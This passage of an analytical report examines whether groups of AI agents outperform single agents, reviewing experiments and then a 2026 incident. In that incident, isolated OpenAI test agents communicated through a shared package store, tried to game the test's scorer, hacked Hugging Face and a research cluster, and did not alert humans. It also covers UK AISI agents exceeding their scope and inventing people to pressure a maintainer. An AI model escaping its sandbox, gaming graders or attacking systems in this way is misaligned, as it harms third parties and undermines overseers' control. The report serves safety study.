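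Anchan and Sen accept the theorem but argue that it gives little guidance on whether to divide a task. The theorem assumes that a single agent never gets worse as its context fills, that handovers add no overhead, and that the group can make N attempts at every step without using extra resources. Tang and colleagues also assume that the agents' final answers are independent, even though the agents have already read one another's reasoning.

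Some experiments support this. Tang and colleagues compared a single agent with a debating group on 900 mathematics problems and 2,500 writing tasks. The group's advantage grew with both the depth and the width of the tasks, but more with depth. *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), which tested simple voting among copies of a model, also found larger gains on problems with more steps. As problems became inherently harder, however, the gains first rose and then fell. Voting helps most when the agents can find the right answer but don't do so reliably.

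### General ability from a network

If groups can combine skills, divide work and correct errors, a network of narrow systems might do everything a person can before any single system does. Researchers usually imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, as one model from one developer.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to general-purpose agents. A service performs a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a part. AI can gradually take over AI research itself, so the services would eventually include one that develops new services. The collection could then acquire almost any ability on demand, although no single service would be generally intelligent. Drexler expected such services to come before general-purpose agents and leave little reason to build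 risky ones. He thought this made the future easier to manage, but he wanted further study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, treat the same possibility, which they call "patchwork AGI", as a safety problem. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work and writes up the results, B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the figures, and D runs code to analyse trends. Tomašev and colleagues say that no agent in the group can do the financial analysis alone. The example is weaker than it looks, because the agents differ mainly in their tools, and one capable model with all the tools might be able to write the report by itself.

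They name several conditions for general ability to emerge in this way:

- The agents need complementary skills and tools. Tomašev and colleagues expect the market to supply these, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and a leading general model is expensive.
- Agents must be able to find and understand one another. Common standards for connecting them, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make this easier.
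- The cost of setting up agents and connecting them must be low. If it stays high, the network remains sparse and general ability arrives later, if at all.
- Something must send each task to the right agents. This could be a central orchestrator, but agents might also find partners through directories or buy their services in a market.

General ability could build up slowly as agents acquire skills. It could also appear suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator, even if every other agent stayed the same. Retesting each agent would not reveal the change. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can, across many fields, and for stable clusters of closely connected agents. People might also fill gaps in the network by doing narrow jobs for it. The researchers count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents still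 set the goals.

All this is a hypothesis. The mechanisms behind it are real, but success on a puzzle or a ledger is much narrower than general ability, and nobody has shown that the gains keep accumulating across unrelated kinds of work.

### Interfaces, trust and the single strong model

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. To write that critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and it is hard to see how separate services could share one. People who design the interfaces in a network have to decide in advance what each part does and what it passes on. A single system can learn its own internal connections, which often work better than anything people would design.

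The orchestrator might itself have to be close to generally intelligent, because combining narrow services to do unfamiliar work seems to require a broad understanding of the world. In that case, achieving general ability through a network would still require building something close to a general agent.

Agents from different owners also need reasons to cooperate and to believe one another. Hammond and colleagues expect these agents to inspire little trust by default, because they can deceive people and their owners can easily create or delete them. Tomašev and colleagues propose addressing this with markets that include reputations and oversight. They also note that copies of one model may work together more easily. But copies have fewer complementary skills and share more errors, so the groups that are easiest to coordinate may gain the least from working together.

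Finally, a single strong model may reach these capabilities before a group does. Ngo thought the first strongly superhuman system would most likely be a single open-ended agent, while agreeing that AI services might replace people in most intellectual jobs before then. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not handle software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which leaves fewer tasks that need a network of agents. Tang and colleagues cite research in which the advantage of groups shrank as the underlying models improved.

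Groups would matter even after such a model arrived. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo argues that the model's owners would have strong incentives to make many copies and let them share what they discover. The copies could still search in parallel, divide long projects and leave notes for one another, and each would be far more capable than the agents in today's experiments.

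## Whether groups add ability or only more computing

The other main objection to the argument for concern is that a group adds computing power but no new ability. If so, a developer could learn what a group can do by testing a single agent with the same computing power as the group.

"A single agent with the same budget" can mean an agent that spends the budget on one long run, or one that makes many separate attempts and is judged on the best. A group that beats the long run may still do worse than the best of the separate attempts, so anyone who claims that groups add ability has to compare the group with both.

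### Five group designs and one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested the objection directly. They gave one agent and five kinds of group the same number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning, not counting the prompt and the final answer. The questions came from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and each required several facts. The models came from three families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5). The groups worked as follows:

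- sequential: a planner split the question into steps for a chain of workers
- subtasks: workers solved separate parts of the question at the same time
- roles: workers acted as solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic
- debate: two agents answered, then criticised each other's answers
- ensemble: several agents answered independently and a judge chose one answer

Apart from the debaters and the ensemble's judge, each group had an aggregator that put together the final answer, and the debate ended with one too. Average accuracy across all models and both collections was:

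| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela report that the single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in any design. It also used fewer tokens than the groups. But its lead over debate shrank from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to less than 1 point at 10,000.

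They also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do at least as well as the group. The group's agents write their messages from the same context that the single agent sees in full, so by the data processing inequality those messages cannot carry more information about the correct answer than the context does. The single agent could also write the same messages to itself and answer from them, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the group's.

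The proof is correct, but it applies to an agent that makes perfect use of its context. A real model has limited computing power, so processing can help it even without adding information, as training helped AlphaZero. The proof also assumes that the group learns nothing from outside C, but an agent that runs a program or opens a web page does. Tran and Kiela's experiments included no tools.

The researchers tested the assumption that a single agent uses its context perfectly by damaging that context. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still beat the sequential group, but at 70 per cent the group was clearly better. Blanking out tokens had a similar effect. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, so a cluttered context alone isn't enough to make a group worthwhile.

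Average scores also don't show some of what matters for safety, because a group can do worse overall and still succeed at particular tasks where a single agent failed. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent answered 33 per cent correctly and the sequential group 29 per cent, but the group was right on 72 questions that the single agent got wrong.

### Gains and losses by type of task

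In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared groups of agents with single agents on tasks that require tools. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. In the independent design, agents worked separately and an aggregator only joined their outputs. A centralised group had an orchestrator, a decentralised group debated, and a hybrid group combined elements of both. Prompts and tools were the same for every design, and systems used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

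The best and worst group designs changed the single agent's average score by these relative amounts:

| Task | One agent's score | Worst group design | Best group design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

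The average change was −0.3 per cent, but the results varied so much that this average is not very informative. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting it. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so two of its three agents did nothing useful. Financial analysis is easier to divide, because separate agents can study company filings, regulatory news and operations.

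In the financial result, the independent design produced a 57 per cent gain. About 70 per cent of the largest gain was therefore available without communication between agents, which is closer to accumulation than to emergence. This weakens the result as a counterexample to the objection, even though the budgets were supposed to be equal.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict performance from the language model's capability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measures of coordination. It explained 37 per cent of the variation in held-out results, but a much simpler version without the coordination measures explained 36 per cent. The full model picked the best design for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice.

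The model also produced a rule of thumb that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. In the model's standardised units, adding agents has a benefit of 0.040 and a penalty of 0.236 times the single agent's score. These cancel at 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 per cent. This threshold is uncertain because the estimated benefit is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the penalty is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks.

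Yang and Shi (2026) tested this rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, using simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They published their plan in advance. An orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent handled the database and a third advised on company policy. The group could write up to four times as many tokens as a single agent typically used.

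The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule most clearly predicted a gain, the group did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit in three combinations, the group at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

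This is strong evidence against that group but weaker evidence against groups in general. The orchestrator had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72 per cent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with the descriptions shown. With a different simulated customer, the group that had tied came out 10 points ahead.

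### When one agent can't use the budget

The objection holds only if a single agent could do equally good work with the same amount of computing as the group. In Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment, a single agent and a chain of agents each wrote about 10,000 tokens on ledgers of 100 transactions, but the chain reached the right final balance on 10 per cent of ledgers and the single agent on none. With 20 transactions, the chain was right on 64 per cent and the single agent on 49 per cent, but the chain wrote twice as many tokens, mostly in its handover notes.

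The cause was the length of the context. The single agent got 2.7 per cent of transactions wrong while its context was under 2,000 tokens, but 71 per cent once it passed 36,000. Tran and Kiela had to damage the context artificially to reverse their result, whereas here ordinary work was enough. A single agent that cleared its context and left itself notes would probably do as well as the chain, but it would then differ from a chain of identical agents mostly in name.

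Thinking for longer can also reach a limit. Anchan and Sen consider an agent that is wrong 16.1 per cent of the time on its normal budget and would still be wrong 8 per cent of the time with unlimited thinking. Because of shared errors, even a very large vote is wrong at least ρ × 16.1 per cent of the time, where ρ is again the probability that all the voters share one answer. For the same amount of computing, a vote with enough voters is therefore more accurate than longer thinking if ρ is below about 0.5, while longer thinking is more accurate if ρ is higher.

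Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, measured such a limit on a machine-learning task that involved classifying the nodes of a network. Doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours, also a total of 12 agent-hours, scored 5.4 points more than one agent did in 6 hours. The researchers varied session length only on this task, so longer sessions might help more on others.

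### What agents gain by communicating

Comparing one agent with a group changes both the number of agents and how they work. To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers can compare a communicating group with the same number of agents working separately. Wang and colleagues did this with a 27-billion-parameter model on 12 long tasks, including proving mathematical results, writing fast code for graphics processors and exploiting a browser flaw. Each agent worked for 12 hours. Agents in a team of ten shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles, and an automatic scorer identified the best result.

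On the network task, a team of ten scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1. Eight of the 12 tasks showed the same pattern. This is evidence against even the stronger form of the objection, because the independent agents had as many hours and attempts as the team.

Whether teams keep their lead at larger budgets depends on a trade-off. If B agents form teams of k, the expected best score is approximately

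μₖ + σₖ × a(B/k)

where μₖ is a team's average score, σₖ is how much its scores vary from run to run, and a(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Larger teams may have a higher average, but they leave fewer teams to choose from. With 100 agents on the network task:

- independent agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92

The formula predicts a 13 per cent advantage for the teams, and the measured advantage was 17 per cent. The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, and it predicted the wrong winner on three of the 12 tasks. In the experiments, ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on ten tasks. The largest difference was on a task that involved turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, where the best independent agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.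 On the browser task, the teams' best score was 17 per cent higher. Each of these results for ten teams comes from only 10 or 11 team runs.

More communication did not always improve results. Ten separate teams of ten outperformed a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them. They attribute this to agents copying one another until everyone pursues the same solution. The forum's index also showed the largest teams only new and unread posts, which may have hurt their performance further.

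A search in theoretical physics shows in more detail what agents can gain from one another. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked up to 48 agents to find materials models with a larger energy gap, which would make an unusual state of electrons more robust. From one starting model, the best group increased the gap at least 10.8-fold in every test used during the search. Six isolated agents with the same tools increased it between 1.1-fold and 3.2-fold.

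Zhang and colleagues traced how a group of 18 agents reached its best result. One agent found a 1.3-fold gain by changing the amplitude of the electrons' wave functions, and another reached a 2.4-fold gain by also changing their phase. A third combined pieces that six agents had found and, after further searching, reached a 10.56-fold gain. The large gains required changing amplitude and phase together, which the group did in 45 per cent of its requests and isolated agents did in less than 1 per cent of theirs.

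They also emphasise that the group tried 38 search strategies in two hours, against 6 for two isolated agents, but that is only about two strategies per group member and three per isolated agent. The combination of partial results is better evidence of emergence than the number of strategies. Each member used fewer tokens than an isolated agent, but the group could have used more in total, so the experiment doesn't show what one agent could do with as many tokens as the whole group.

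### Searching for flaws and building games

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar comparison in computer security. The company gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

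This works out at about 10 vulnerabilities per million tokens for the group and 3 for the independent agents. But about half of the group's findings were outside the core code, and the independent agents were confined to that code. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability when only the core code is counted. Much of the group's apparent advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to search, and a single agent could also have been given that freedom.

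Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of results, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. Those 12 are a small share of the group's 266 findings but more than half of the independent agents' 21. Members of the group also built tools and began to specialise, although the experiment cannot show how much this contributed to the group's results.

Coordination was much harder when the agents' work had to fit together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

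The models did differ in how they worked together. In groups of 80, agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the final version, often because they conflicted. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted. A new model can therefore change what a group can do, even when the instructions and tools stay the same.

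### Efficiency and safety

The objection that groups add only more computing matters when choosing the cheapest way to answer questions. A single agent is often as good as a group and uses fewer tokens, particularly on short tasks and tasks that are hard to split up.

Safety depends on what people can achieve with the systems they deploy, including any extra computing they can afford. If 45 agents find a serious vulnerability that one agent would have missed, the danger to the software is the same whether they succeeded by interacting or only by using more computing. A single-agent evaluation with a small budget would therefore underestimate the risk even if interaction added no new ability.

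On tasks where groups add only more computing, developers can discover what a group could do by giving single agents more time or more attempts, which is easier than testing every possible group. But even 100 separate attempts may not be enough when groups also add ability, as in the proof task. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that evaluations of single agents may understate what teams can do.

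### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The result of a comparison with equal token budgets can depend on which tokens count. In Anchan and Sen's longest ledgers, the single agent and the chain wrote about the same amount, but the single agent read 2 million tokens per ledger and the chain 0.2 million, because the single agent reread its growing context at every step. A limit on all tokens would therefore work against the single agent there, but in customer service it would work against the group. Yang and Shi's single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote in a customer service pilot, so the limit would mostly penalise a group for giving several agents the same instructions. Yang and Shi limited only what the agents wrote. A fair comparison would report both the tokens read and the tokens written, and let the single agent choose between one long run and several attempts.

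Elapsed time should be considered separately from total computing, because agents working in parallel can use the same amount of computing in less time. If a model writes 100 tokens per second, one agent would need about 75 hours to write 27 million tokens, while 45 agents working in parallel would need 1 hour and 40 minutes. This difference could matter if a defender needs a day to repair a flaw.

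*AgentRoom* (2026) measured both quality and computing use on a coding task. One agent took 550 seconds and scored 0.544 for quality. Two agents in a shared workspace used about twice the computing, took 561 seconds and scored 0.669. Two agents that worked separately and merged their code at the end used as much computing as the pair in the workspace but scored only 0.456, so the extra computing alone does not explain the gain. Adding a third agent to the workspace reduced the score to 0.553. A language model judged the quality, and these figures cover only one task.

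The single agent should also have the same tools as the group, including access to accounts and permission to change things. But if a deployed system divides its tools among agents, researchers also need to test that arrangement, since giving one agent all the tools would measure a different system.

Experiments with "hidden profiles", a design from social psychology, illustrate the same problem with information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the design to LLM agents. Every agent gets a set of shared facts, plus some that no other agent has. No agent can identify the right option alone, but the group can if its members share what they know. A single agent given every fact serves as the upper limit for comparison.

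In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 per cent of the time. Groups based on Mythos 5 were right about 85 per cent of the time, and groups based on other models only 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most groups had based their decision on what everyone already knew, either because nobody mentioned the decisive facts or because nobody insisted on them.

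These results support Tran and Kiela's view that dividing information among agents reduces performance. But an organisation that restricts each agent to part of its records may have no fully informed agent to use instead. If the restrictions are meant to stop any agent from working out a secret, the group should be compared with a member that has only its own facts. A group that succeeds 85 per cent of the time at a task no member could do alone has a group capability, even though an agent with all the facts would do better.

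## The 2026 incident in which isolated test agents organised themselves

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to communicate, organised themselves and attacked another company. This is the strongest real-world case so far of a group capability that matters for safety. But it was not an experiment comparing the group with single agents, so it is hard to say how much working together added to what each agent could do alone.

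Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report. The other account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both independent research organisations. It reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. The three took no payment from OpenAI.

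### Impossible tasks and a shared store

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a security test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the flaws cannot lead to the flag, which the test's makers did not intend. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

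Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. But they all installed software from the same internal store, called Artifactory. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The next evening, an agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using the store and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

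By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. According to OpenAI's technical report, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on this message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 (93/198 divided by 7/700).

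The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most were looking for information about ExploitGym's automated scorer, which they also tried to trick into passing work that broke the rules of the test. On 10 July, one agent gained access to several Hugging Face accounts and shared that access on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a weakness in the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in, some only briefly, and the total number of participants reached about 700. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

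Some agents refused to take part, and many others acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. The investigators found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. A security alert led the company to discover it on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

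The attack gained the agents nothing. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce correct flags by a route the test did not allow. After reading the published paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, and a thousand agents, most of them copies of one model, spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not include it, so any of them could have submitted the flag and received full marks.

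### Coordinators, rules and volunteers

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same impossible task and a much larger budget found the board. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the second agent became the main coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that began with this coordinator.

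It did not control the whole group, however. The investigators estimate that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Agents with the same task formed teams, while others specialised in one part of a larger project. Agents also understood very brief messages from unfamiliar agents, perhaps because most were copies of one model working on similar problems. This fits Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion that copies may work together more easily.

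Agents that share files and tools can easily ruin one another's work, so the group developed rules. An agent could "own" a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file disappeared that only its owner was supposed to change, and the owner did not respond. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to use it. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone.

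The rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another asked for its work to be left alone and later found it overwritten. Some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked the queue for the rest.

Useful habits spread among the agents without anyone imposing them. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, set one up too because the main list of messages had become too long. Its mailbox slowly came into use, and later agents copied the arrangement. Four days later, after a case of mistaken identity, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without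 checking the signature.

Most unusually, agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run dangerous experiments. One volunteer announced an experiment that might crash its computer and promised to report back. It never did, and within about ten minutes the others concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to try it. Another agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that its score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others, and the agent seems to have given in.

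Hammond and colleagues had expected agents from different owners to trust one another very little. These agents all belonged to one company, and the investigators saw almost no free-riding. Many of the volunteers believed they could no longer pass, though, so their behaviour was not purely altruistic. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and only 21 as wanting to help the others. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

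### Could one agent have done it?

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that "even very long-lived agents of a similar capability level" probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI makes a slightly stronger claim, describing the agents' pooled abilities as "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

The dangerous experiments are the best evidence that a group of agents can learn things a lone agent can't. An agent that destroys its own working environment can't continue, so it learns nothing from the result. An agent also stops running when it submits its answer, so it never finds out what the scorer does next. In a group, other agents are still running and can use what the experiment reveals. This advantage comes from how the test worked, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how clever the agents were.

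In one project, different agents proposed, revived and carried out an experiment to learn about the scorer. One agent proposed it on 9 July, and several others with little time left tried versions of it. The proposer eventually decided that the risk to its own task was too high and dropped out. The coordinator later revived the project and appointed agents to find volunteers. Early on 11 July, a new volunteer made the sacrifice and, with technical help from about half a dozen others, obtained part of the information that the group wanted.

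A single agent could have done something similar if it had been able to restart with its notes intact, running one dangerous experiment after another and learning from each. The group's advantage here came partly from a memory that outlasted its members, and partly from the number of agents it could lose and still continue. OpenAI's rules gave each agent only one run, so in that environment this was a real group capability.

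The evidence for the other milestones is weaker, mainly because nobody ran a controlled comparison like Wang and colleagues' comparison of teams with independent agents. The thousands of agents that never found the board are not a fair control group, because agents that had harder tasks and reasoned more were more likely to find it. Wijk and colleagues also compare the group with one long-lived agent, not with 1,200 agents working separately, so their finding does not refute the objection that groups add only computing power.

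The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult some of the milestones were. They could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to get past the scorer, which was the purpose of most of their work.

The investigation also relied heavily on AI. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the coordination seem more impressive than it was. They noticed no deliberate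 deception but could not rule it out.

The investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and its own researchers could not use it either. Nobody outside the company could therefore rerun the test, with or without the message board. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the published report. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which were similar to ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier post. None of the seven covered how the behaviour had arisen in training.

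The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the transcripts they had came from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Mistakes in the analysis are very unlikely to explain all of the apparent organisation among the agents, but they could easily have affected the judgement that no single agent would have got as far.

### New ability, old skills or a foreseeable accident

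The simplest sceptical explanation is that the agents used skills they already had, and the message board only let them share the results. There is good evidence for this. ExploitGym exists because developers already suspect that models can break into software, and some of the agents were very capable without any help. A single agent gained access to the Hugging Face accounts and found the first weakness in the company's systems. On 9 July, two agents independently broke through the same layer of isolation around their tests.

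But this explanation is compatible with a group capability, which doesn't require any member to learn a new skill. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that shared discoveries let the agents carry out an attack that might otherwise have failed. He contrasts this with Anthropic's experiment, in which groups and separate agents found similar numbers of vulnerabilities per token in the same code. He thinks coordination helps more in real attacks, because many attackers can do more before the defenders respond. This is plausible, but nobody measured it in this case.

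Another explanation is that OpenAI created the conditions for the incident and should have expected something like it. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool. It later found that some agents had learned during training to improvise channels when they lacked this tool, and that training had reinforced the habit. In the ExploitGym runs, agents that reasoned more were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI used a monitoring system elsewhere but did not run it on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym.

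Those tests concern what the agents tended to do, so they help explain why the attack happened but not what the group was capable of. The explanation was also made in hindsight. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to ExploitGym agents communicating through the store, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. These people had much better information than any outsider but did not anticipate the attack, even though researchers had published general warnings about such groups in 2025.

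Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has described how wrong her expectations were. After reading OpenAI's first public statement, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She thought reports of agents "leaving notes" might be a garbled description of the summaries that agents write for themselves. She also expected to find that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. She did not expect them to sacrifice their own tasks for one another, or to put so much work into deceiving the scorer.

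Cotra considers the incident far more severe than any misalignment that developers had previously made public. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she wrote, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a personal judgement of the agents' motives and ambition as well as their achievements, not a measurement. Her surprise is better evidence for the narrower point that an expert who already knew something had gone wrong did not imagine an organisation of a thousand agents. But she was working from a short public statement, so her surprise does not show that someone with all of OpenAI's records would have been equally surprised.

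Those records would probably have been enough to predict that agents given impossible tasks would cheat and leave one another messages, since agents had done both in May. Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers would have been much harder to predict, as would an attack by 700 agents on a company uninvolved in running the test. The incident therefore supports the claim that groups of agents can surprise their developers, although there had been warning signs.

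### What OpenAI had misjudged about the sandbox

The incident is consistent with the argument that an environment limits what can emerge, because the agents did only what their environment made possible. But OpenAI had thought that this environment allowed much less. The store was there so that agents could install software without direct access to the internet. Its designers had not built it to keep users apart, and in May all the agents used the same login. The agents did not need a security flaw to set up the first message board, because they used permissions that OpenAI had given them.

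Later the agents exploited flaws in the store, some of them previously unknown. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but tests can't cover weaknesses no one has thought of. The environment also turned out to include much of the internet, including the paper from which the agents got their mistaken idea of the scorer.

In early July the store broke down under the volume of the agents' activity. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. This also erased the message board, although the leaders of the response did not understand how important the board was. The first agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 on 7 July. The store still connected the agents, and by 17:00 the next day some were communicating through it again by a different method. The hiders in hide-and-seek similarly pulled ramps indoors when they could no longer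 lock them in place.

After Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some reported to the board that their logins no longer worked, and the attack ended. Activity had already fallen sharply. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, probably because of some outside process. They included all eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The fall in activity may mean that the group depended on its coordinators, but it could also reflect the loss of many ordinary members or the attack's failure to produce the information the agents wanted.

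After losing access to Hugging Face, agents that were still running turned back to OpenAI's own network between 13 and 19 July and gained full control of a research cluster. Limiting one part of the environment did little to contain them while other parts remained open.

### A smaller case at the UK AI Security Institute

Agents based on another company's model also made contact that same month, during a security challenge that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was running with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project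 and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts. As at OpenAI, agents in separate runs communicated by leaving things where others could reach them. But the institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope.

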